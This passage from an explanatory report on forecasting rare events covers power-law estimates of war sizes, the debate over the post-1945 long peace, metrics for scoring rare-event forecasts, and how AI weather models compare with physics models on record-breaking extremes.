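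Crisis models are especially prone to fitting coincidences because they use many inputs and few events. Suppose an 80-year record contains one crisis, and a model has 30 inputs that vary independently and are unrelated to crises. The chance that a particular input has its highest or lowest value in the crisis year is 2 in 80. The chance that at least one of the 30 does is 53%, and it is higher still if combinations of inputs are counted. The fitted model will then give a crisis probability near 100% whenever that input is as extreme again and near zero otherwise, so it will raise false alarms when conditions resemble the last crisis and miss crises of other kinds.

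In the coup example, Firth's correction gives a crisis risk of 75% in years with a coup attempt and 0.6% in other years. The 75% is based on one real year and one imaginary year that the correction adds, which counts as half a crisis year and half a non-crisis year.

### Why trees give flat forecasts

Decision trees have a different limitation. A tree sorts past cases into groups, for example by whether inflation was above or below 40%, and predicts the average outcome of the new case's group. If the highest inflation in the training data was 100%, a country with 1,000% is in the same group as one with 100% and gets the same forecast.

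A random forest averages the predictions of its trees, so its forecasts always stay within the range of past outcomes, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. A forest trained on wars that killed at most 50,000 people a year could never forecast 60,000. If the outcome is yes or no and every past case is a no, the forest gives every new case a probability of zero. Boosted trees add up corrections instead of averaging, so they can forecast somewhat beyond past outcomes, but like a forest's, their forecasts stop changing once the inputs move outside the range in the training data.

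The problem is easiest to see outside politics. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* describes attempts to forecast corn yields in years hotter and drier than any in the training data. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a random forest predicted the same radius for one planet whenever its star's temperature was below 4,500 kelvin. *Progression* (2024) compares four methods on simulated inputs far outside the training range. The ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario.

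Some of the better methods in that comparison continue the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. Logistic regression does something similar with the log-odds. If each extra 10 points of inflation doubled the odds of a crisis within the record, the model keeps doubling them beyond it. No past case can show whether the danger keeps rising, which would make a flat forecast too low, or levels off, which would make a straight-line forecast too high.

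### Borrowing events from elsewhere

Forecasters can get more events by predicting a broader category, such as mass killing instead of genocide. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that there are too few genocides to train a model on. The political scientist Barbara Harff counted only 36 worldwide between 1955 and 1997, even after including attempts to destroy political groups. By the rule of thumb of ten events per weight, 36 events would support three or four risk factors. The project also wants to avoid disputes over the word "genocide", which is politically charged. In 2013, for instance, France spoke of genocide in the Central African Republic while pressing for a UN peacekeeping force.

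To turn a forecast of mass killing into a forecast of genocide, analysts need to know what share of mass killings are genocides. If a country has a 4% risk of mass killing and a quarter of mass killings are genocides, its risk of genocide is 1%. This assumes that the share is the same in every country. If genocides have partly different causes, the countries at the top of a mass-killing ranking may not be those most at risk of genocide. When the narrower event has never happened, analysts have to estimate the share from zero cases. They can count nuclear false alarms, for example, but none has led to a nuclear war.

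Pooling many countries' records also adds events, but it assumes that the same conditions carry the same risk in each country. The United States has had no civil war since 1865, so any forecast of one has to rely on other countries or on the distant past. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) simulated how deadly hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria would be. They divided first-year deaths in past civil wars by each country's population, picked one ratio at random, and applied it to the population of the country being simulated. They then drew the war's length and the yearly changes in its intensity from the historical record. In past conflicts, each additional year carried a risk of about 10% that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

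The most likely totals were about 10,000 battle deaths in the United States and Nigeria and about 50,000 in China and India. But most of the simulated totals fell between 1,000 and a million, a range too wide for most planning. The method also ties first-year deaths to population, although Clauset and colleagues found that the two are poorly correlated. Because each simulation starts with a war in progress, the method doesn't estimate the probability that one will begin.

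When people understand how a system works, they can reason from causes instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) notes that simulations based on known models can help predict events that have not yet occurred. The software used in the studies it reviews includes a fluid-flow simulator.

No comparable equations exist for war. An analyst can still break a disaster into steps, estimate each one and multiply, but the result depends on how the steps are related. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both, they fail together on about one day in 200. Assuming independence would then make the estimate about 50 times too low.

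### Extrapolating from smaller wars

Forecasters can also use small events to estimate the frequency of large ones. In the mid-20th century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which

chance that a war kills more than x people ∝ x⁻ᵃ

If war sizes follow a power law with exponent a = 0.5, a war 100 times larger is a tenth as likely, because 100 to the power −0.5 is 1/10. If a is 0.7, it is about 4% as likely. If war sizes followed a bell curve, as human height does, a war 100 times larger would effectively never occur. A forecaster can estimate a from the many smaller wars and extend the power law to sizes that no war has reached.

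*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restated the results. There were 95 wars, an average of one every 1.91 years, and a power law fits the 51 that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. The reported exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07. It describes the probability of a war of a particular size, so the probability of a war exceeding a given size falls with an exponent of 0.53.

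In these data, the Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths. Extending the curve gives a chance of about 13% per century for a war ten times as deadly. The chance falls to 6% if the exponent is 0.07 higher and rises to 24% if it is 0.07 lower. All three estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest war on record.

Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tended to become less intense after a year with more than about 500 deaths, so very large civil wars are rarer than the curve for wars between states implies. They found no such tendency in large wars between states, though they had only 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts to examine. A forecaster who used the interstate curve for civil wars would predict too many very large ones.

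Power laws with an exponent below 1 also make historical averages misleading. With an exponent of 0.53, a war ten times larger is about 0.3 times as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. Most of the expected harm therefore lies in wars larger than any in the record, and the average is infinite if the formula sets no upper limit on deaths. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists deaths in earthquakes and pandemics among quantities with exponents below 1.

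In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts since the first century and found a tail exponent of about 0.67, which would imply an infinite average death toll if tolls had no upper limit. They capped deaths at the world's population to make the average finite. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling to today's population, the historical average was 17.7 million deaths, but they estimated the true average at 36.9 million. A model that learned the average toll from history would therefore forecast about half that estimate, however well it handled class imbalance.

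### How much the peace since 1945 can prove

All of these extrapolations assume that the risk of war has stayed the same. There has been no world war since 1945, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the long peace. If the risk has fallen, forecasts based on two centuries of wars will be too high.

Clauset tested whether the long peace, the relative lack of large wars since 1940, could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated histories in which the risk never changes, keeping the dates of the 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the historical list. In 62% of these histories, some stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars. He estimated in 2018 that the long peace would have to last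 another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

The 62% is the chance of a lull at any point in the record, but if 24 large wars fell at random across the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be only about 10%. This makes the long peace look less ordinary, but it is still weak evidence of change, particularly since researchers chose the starting date after seeing the data.

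Under the same model, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring within 100 years. The simulation cannot produce a deadlier war because it draws only from the sizes of past wars. A random forest has the same limit.

Cirillo and Taleb, using a longer record, similarly concluded that the data are evidence neither for nor against a change. Conflicts that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is 52%.

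The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, replied that the long peace is a fact about the past and that he had never claimed major war was impossible. He also argued that the statistics of war deaths leave out relevant evidence: conquest of territory had almost disappeared, conscription and military spending relative to GDP had fallen, and developed states no longer planned for war with one another. He was reasoning from causes, so his argument weakens if those conditions change. In 2025 there were eight conflicts between states, the most in 80 years, according to DW's *'Conflict Trends'* (2026). That figure counts conflicts of very different sizes, so it is weak evidence about the risk of a world war.

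Other researchers analysed wars of all sizes and found statistical signs of a decline. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change in battle deaths. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used a method that does not fix the number of changes in advance. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994.

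Researchers disagree partly about how to measure a war. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check*, found some evidence of a decline from 1947, but none when using untransformed war sizes. Dividing deaths by world population makes recent wars look smaller. Supporters compare this with using homicide rates instead of totals, since it shows the risk to an average person. Clauset objects that this adjustment treats population growth in Canada as if it should make a war in Yemen deadlier.

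Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, also challenged Clauset's dataset, which includes early wars only between states that Britain or France recognised. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. They used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1951, about 82 wars would have begun in the following 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be below 0.01%.

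A drop in the number of wars after 1950 is well supported, but the evidence is weaker for larger wars. For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the median size, the chance of seeing so few after 1950 would be about 3% if their frequency had not changed. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline. But their test would probably have missed one, because even for wars above the median size it has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall.

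Spagat and colleagues also estimated the probability of a decline directly, which required a prior. For wars of all sizes, the probability was 91% with a prior based on the years 1800 to 1950, and 79% with one based only on 1900 to 1950. For the largest wars, some combinations of prior and death estimates made a decline less likely than not.

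## How can forecasts of very rare events be checked?

Priors, causal reasoning and power laws can all produce a probability for an event that has never happened. Checking that probability means comparing forecasts with outcomes, and there are hardly any outcomes for very rare events.

### How long a test takes

Suppose a model gives each of 165 countries a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year for some disaster, and an evaluator follows the forecasts for ten years. The 1,650 forecasts add up to 1.65 expected events. If the risks are independent, these are the chances of each result:

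| Events in ten years | Forecasts are right | True risk is double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 4% |
| 1 to 3 | 72% | 54% |
| 4 | 6% | 18% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 24% |

A decade without a disaster is unsurprising if the forecasts are right, and it can happen even if they are half as high as they should be. An evaluator who accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly judging accurate forecasts too low would need to see five events in that decade before rejecting them. If the true risk is twice the forecast, this rule detects the error only 24% of the time. Detecting it about 80% of the time would take some 55 years of forecasts.

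Medical statisticians have stricter standards. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of thumb of at least 100 events to measure a model's calibration slope, and 200 to draw a curve of observed against predicted risk. In the example, 100 events would take about 600 years to occur. Riley and colleagues consider these rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how widely the predictions spread.

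A simulation of 100 validation studies shows the danger of small samples. It tested a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 deteriorations, and the outcomes were generated so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk estimated by the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30%.

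Crises also cluster, so 1,650 country-years contain less information than 1,650 independent cases. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) measures how clustering affects confidence intervals for accuracy, using simulations where one case in five was an event. Standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 27% to 41% of the time, instead of the intended 95%, when all cases within a group were equally correlated. They contained it 84% to 93% of the time when the correlation faded from one case to the next. Intervals that allowed for the clustering contained it 92% to 94% of the time in all of these simulations.

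### Accuracy, ranking and precision

Accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, is nearly useless here, as the mass-killing example showed. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model that never warns has an accuracy of one minus the base rate. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that is 99.9%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem. It plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the measure of ranking used in the studies of rebalancing. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Recall depends only on the events and the false positive rate only on the non-events, so the AUC does not change when events become rarer.

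The area under a precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, and for random guessing it equals the base rate. In a simulation for *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, the share of events fell from 50% to 2.5%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) stayed at about 0.76, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.753 to 0.118.

The two curves contain the same information once the base rate is known, because

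odds that a warning is right = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × odds of the event

*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first factor is about 60. At a base rate of 1 in 10, 87% of warnings are right, and at 1 in 100, 39% are. The same formula gives about 6% at 1 in 1,000. Weaker models do worse. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of warnings are right at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% are at a base rate of 3%.

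Researchers disagree about which curve to report the area under. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) argues that the ROC curve is generally inappropriate for rare events because it weights predicting events and non-events equally. Richardson and colleagues reply that low precision reflects the event's rarity as well as the model's skill, so precision is a poor basis for comparing models tested on different data.

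McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the AUC and the precision-recall area differ in how they weight mistakes. Suppose a model ranks a non-event just above an event. Correcting that mistake raises the AUC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but it raises the precision-recall area more if it occurs near the top of the ranking. The better measure therefore depends on the use. An agency that can help only five countries cares most about the top of the ranking, while one that fears misses far more than false alarms also needs to know about events that the model ranked low.

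McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which events are common. In a simulation with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, they repeatedly chose the model with the larger precision-recall area. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. A conflict forecaster who selected models this way might improve forecasts for countries with frequent wars but worsen them for peaceful ones.

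Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUC, which focuses on the top of the ranking without depending on the base rate as precision-recall curves do. It covers only thresholds with a false positive rate below a chosen limit, such as 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished between two models with the same full AUC but different skill at the top. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are also imprecise when samples are small and events are rare, as in crisis data.

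Neither area can show whether a model underpredicts. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so both areas stay the same.

### Scores that test the probabilities themselves

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, penalizes probabilities that are too low. It is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. But the penalty is tiny when events are rare. If every country has a true risk of 0.1%, the correct forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.000999. A forecast of 0.05%, half the true risk, has an expected score only 0.00000025 (0.025%) worse. Even a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.001, which looks excellent unless it is compared with the score for forecasting the base rate.

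The logarithmic score, which is the log loss that many models minimise in training, is more sensitive. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Halving the correct forecast in this example worsens the expected score by about 2.4%, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Most of the extra penalty still comes only when a disaster happens, so checking forecasts with this score still requires observed events.

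### Alarm thresholds as events become rarer

Many evaluators score warnings rather than probabilities, often using the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) examines which measures give a stable alarm threshold as events become rarer. In his simulation, events had an average risk score of about 0.63 and non-events 0.20, and he kept both distributions fixed while the base rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The threshold with the best F1 score rose from about 0.55 to 0.99, which would produce almost no warnings. Results for the Matthews correlation coefficient, another common measure, were almost the same.

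Nikolopoulos proposes "rare-event-stable" measures instead, mainly

recall ÷ (α × false positive rate + 1 − α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that an institution chooses to reflect how much it minds false alarms. The formula leaves out the base rate, so the best threshold hardly depends on it. With α at 0.5, it averaged 0.39.

Keeping the warning threshold stable as events become rarer can produce far more false alarms per event caught. Under the score distributions in the simulation, a threshold of 0.39 catches about 91% of events and flags about 8% of non-events. At a base rate of 1 in 100, it raises about nine false alarms for every event caught. At 1 in a million, it raises more than 80,000. Nikolopoulos justifies this by assuming that the harm from a miss grows in proportion to the event's rarity, so missing the one-in-a-million event would be 10,000 times worse than missing the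 1-in-100 event. That may be plausible for some disasters, but an event is not more harmful just because it is rarer.

He also tested the measures on 45,000 borrowers, of whom 6.6% had defaulted, and removed defaulters until they made up only 0.1% of the sample. The threshold that maximized F1 ranged from 16% to 71%. The new measure's thresholds averaged 1% to 4%, depending on α, although the abstract gives 4% to 9%. The model's probabilities stayed the same, so they became far too high as he removed defaulters. Prior correction, which adjusts probabilities for the changed default rate, would turn a forecast of 20% in the full data into about 0.35% in the final sample.

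If the probabilities are calibrated and the costs are fixed, an institution can set a stable threshold without any of these measures. It should warn when

probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for issuing a warning is a forecast probability of 1%, whatever the base rate. The event's rarity affects how often a forecast reaches that threshold.

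Nikolopoulos also argues that the AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer and so stops distinguishing between models. Rarity cannot cause this when the distributions of model scores for events and non-events stay fixed, and Richardson and colleagues found no such change in a similar simulation. Nikolopoulos presents his measures as a complement to proper scores, which he recommends for choosing and calibrating the model.

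### The forecaster's dilemma

Outside research, people usually examine forecasts after a disaster. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015; published in a journal in 2017) uses this case and the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate a flaw in judging forecasts only by the disasters that happened.

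One simulation drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, an unconditional forecaster always predicted 0, and an extremist always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
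|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part was usually fairly high and chance pushed the result higher. Because only one third of the variance is predictable, the perfect forecast before such an outcome averages 0.67. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which happens to be closer to 2.

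This reversal depends on the outcome being hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variance predictable, the perfect forecaster also scored best on extreme events. Wars and financial crises are hard to predict, so the dilemma matters for them.

Forecasters who know they will be judged only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that they aren't penalized for false alarms if nobody checks the quiet periods. Evaluators can avoid this bias by grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. For example, they can take all the cases given a 10% risk and count how many became disasters.

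### How low a sound forecast can be before a disaster

The same effect applies to yes-or-no events, where simple algebra shows its size. Let p be the forecast probability, b the base rate and v the variance of the forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, a share p of the cases with forecast p become events. Each forecast therefore counts in proportion to p when one averages over the events:

average p before events = (average of p²) ÷ (average of p)

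The average of p² is b² + v, and for calibrated forecasts the average of p is b. So

average p before events = (b² + v) / b = b + v/b

With a base rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, v is 0.0009, and an unbiased model's average forecast before an event is 0.01 + 0.09, or 10%. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 10% risk to 100 of 1,000 cases and zero risk to the other 900. Ten events occur, all in the first group. The model identified every case at risk and had no bias, but its forecast before each of the ten events still gave a 90% chance that no event would occur.

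The calibrated mass-killing model in the earlier example gave 30 countries a risk of 6.7% and the other 138 a risk of 0.7%. Its forecasts for the countries where killings then occurred would average just 4.7%. For that average to reach 50% at a base rate of 1%, the model's forecasts across all countries would need a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, which requires much better information about which countries are in danger.

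Low probabilities before a disaster are weak evidence that forecasts are biased, though they do not rule bias out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 cases a 10% probability, and 20 events occur instead of the expected 10. The forecasts were half as high as they should have been, but the average forecast before those events is still 10%, so the error can be found only by comparing the number of events with the number expected.

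### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

Forecasts of death tolls or temperatures need a score that covers every possible outcome. The most common is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold z. A lower CRPS is better, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

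Suppose a conflict has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. An honest forecaster reports a 10% chance, an alarmist 50%, and a complacent forecaster zero.

| Forecast chance of 1,000 deaths | CRPS if nobody dies | CRPS if 1,000 die | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 10 | 810 | 90 |
| 50% (alarmist) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0% (complacent) | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

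The honest forecast has the best expected score, but after a disaster the alarmist looks better.

Scoring all the cases but giving disasters extra weight rewards forecasters for overstating the risk, as Lerch and colleagues explain. If errors under the logarithmic score count ten times as much after a disaster, a forecaster does best by multiplying the odds of disaster by ten, which turns a true risk of 1% into a forecast of 9%. Class weights distort a model's probabilities in the same way during training.

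The threshold-weighted CRPS solves the problem by weighting values of z instead of outcomes. In its simplest form, it adds up the same squared gaps but only above a chosen level, whether or not the outcome reached that level. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a study of weather forecasts, gives the example of a place where the record temperature is 40 °C and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the ordinary CRPS is 1.45 and the part above 40 °C is almost the same. If it reaches only 38 °C, the ordinary CRPS is 2.44 and the part above 40 °C is 0.60. That 0.60 is the penalty for a false alarm, and it would be the same for any temperature up to 40 °C.

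In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restores the correct ranking of the forecasters. For the highest 5% of values, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The extremist is easy to identify, but the perfect forecaster, who knows everything about the predictable part, scores almost the same as the unconditional one, who knows nothing about it. Lerch and colleagues also found that focusing on the tail did not generally help statistical tests pick the better of two forecasts. In one experiment with about five observations expected in the tail, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score did much better than tail-focused tests when the tail was extreme.

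### Calibration in the tail

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecast can be badly wrong about outcomes so rare that the error hardly affects its expected score. They therefore propose checking the tail directly, in two steps.

The first step tests how often extremes occur, using the occurrence ratio:

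occurrence ratio = number of extremes observed ÷ sum of their forecast probabilities

Suppose a model gives each of 400 cases a 2% chance of more than 1,000 deaths. The forecasts add up to eight expected cases, so if 12 cases pass that level, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the model underpredicted extremes. With only eight expected, however, 12 or more would occur by chance about 11% of the time even if the forecasts were right. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide expected by observed, so in their results a value below 1 indicates underprediction.

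The other step tests forecasts of severity. If a model implies that half of the cases with more than 1,000 deaths will exceed 3,000, about half should do so. The same should hold for any other share the model predicts.

A forecast can pass either step and fail the other. If a model puts the chance of every extreme outcome at half its true value, it still passes the severity step, because the relative chances of large and very large disasters are correct. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who issues high-risk and low-risk forecasts in the right proportions but at the wrong times. The occurrence ratio is then exactly 1, but the forecasts made before extremes understate their severity. A forecast that passes both steps may still be of little use, since one that always repeats the correct long-run distribution passes without using any current information.

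A forecast can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail. The usual overall check is whether outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. Allen and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecaster whose predictions are too high half the time and too low the other half. The errors cancel in the overall check but not in the tail.

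Modellers can train forecast models for tail calibration. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, added a penalty for tail errors when training models of British wind speeds. The penalty made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened overall calibration. Using a more flexible model without the penalty did not fix the tail calibration.

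All of these checks require choosing how extreme an outcome must be to count. A low threshold brings in more cases, but a model that handles moderate events well may still fail on the worst ones. Raising the threshold leaves fewer cases to test. At the most extreme threshold that Van Velthoven and colleagues examined, a year of twice-daily data for the world's land outside Antarctica contained only 28 cases of record heat, and some of those may have belonged to the same heatwave.

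## Do AI weather models underpredict record-breaking extremes?

Forecasts of record weather are much easier to check than forecasts of wars, because thousands of local records are broken every year. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid squares. For each square and calendar month, they used the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 as the records. Checking twice a day, they found that these were broken 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind in 2020.

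Heat records made up about 0.09% of all cases, a smaller share than wars made up in King and Zeng's data, but there were more than 150 times as many heat records as wars. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid squares, so there were far fewer independent events than records.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES solves equations for the motion and heating of the air. The AI models are neural networks that learned how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, and they repeat that step to forecast days ahead. They learned this from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physics model.

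### Too few records, and too mild

Across all cases in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at record-breaking cases, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time up to ten days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the record-breaking events were. This error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

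Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data. Such a cap would resemble the flat forecasts of decision trees. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same data. Physics World reported that the team is now testing some. In a press release from Zhang's university, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

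Testing forecasts only on records that occurred can favor a model that predicts extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

### What training on squared error does

The three AI models issue point forecasts and were trained to minimise error measures such as squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C. On every such day, the best forecast by this measure is 37.8 °C, which is below the record despite the 30% chance of breaking it.

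The simple bell-curve model that Lerch and colleagues simulated, with a perfect forecaster who knows only the predictable part of each outcome, shows how large the effect can be. If that part makes up a share R of the variance, the forecasts before an outcome y standard deviations above the average will themselves average

R × y

so they fall short by (1 − R) × y. The shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the outcome is, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. The forecasts also vary less than the outcomes, so they rarely reach extreme levels.

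| Predictable share of the variance | Average forecast before an outcome of 4 | Forecasts above the 1-in-1,000 level, as a share of the outcomes above it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.8 | 76% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 56% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 28% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| 33% | 1.3 | 0.004% |

This forecaster has no upper limit on its predictions and makes no avoidable error. Van Velthoven and colleagues also make the general point that underprediction that grows with the margin by which a record is broken is not by itself evidence of a structural limit.

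HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as real weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing such a run with an estimate of the average mistakes a difference in forecast type for a difference in quality.

This difference helps explain why HRES forecasts more records, but it cannot explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that were broken. In the simple model, a run drawn at random from the possible outcomes would, on average, fall short of an extreme by as much as the perfect average does, and its typical error would be larger because it adds random variation of its own. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues report that when heat records were broken in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other runs in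 more than 80% of cases, whereas a randomly drawn run would be warmer about half the time. HRES may generally run hotter than the other runs, or it may benefit from the data used to check it.

### Misses from the AI models, false alarms from the physics

Zhang also co-authored a later paper that counts both kinds of error, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team tested HRES and three AI models, including Aurora, on 2022 records, giving all four the same starting data and checking them against the same observations. The table pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

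| Model | Recall, heat | Precision, heat | Heat records forecast per record that fell | Recall, wind | Precision, wind | Wind records forecast per record that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53% | 35% | 1.52 | 38% | 38% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 9% | 32% | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18% | 50% | 0.37 | 4% | 24% | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 27% | 71% | 0.38 | 10% | 64% | 0.15 |

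All three AI models forecast too few records, including cold records. HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records but about 50% too many heat records. When the AI models did forecast a heat record, however, they were right more often than HRES.

The ranking depended on the score used. HRES ranked first when only record-breaking cases were scored. At longer ranges, it lost to every AI model on a squared-error score that covers all cases but measures error only beyond the record. That score also has a bias, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues then separated calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. The models were similar at discrimination, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat worse, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration.

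A user can correct poor calibration without retraining the model. If temperatures of 42 °C have often followed forecasts of 38 °C, a forecaster can issue a warning at 38 °C. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to turn each model's point forecasts for 2020 into probabilities. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every weather variable and forecast range they tested. They fitted and tested the correction on the same year, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, and a real forecaster would do somewhat worse.

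### Testing models that give probabilities

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by running a forecast many times with small differences. The share of runs that pass the record is the forecast probability of a new record. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-run physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). WeatherGen is an operational version of GenCast, which generates possible weather the way image generators produce pictures.

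They also tested the physics ensemble with a statistical correction of the kind weather services routinely make. Using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the correction fits a bell curve for each grid square, with a centre and width that depend on the average and spread of the physics runs.

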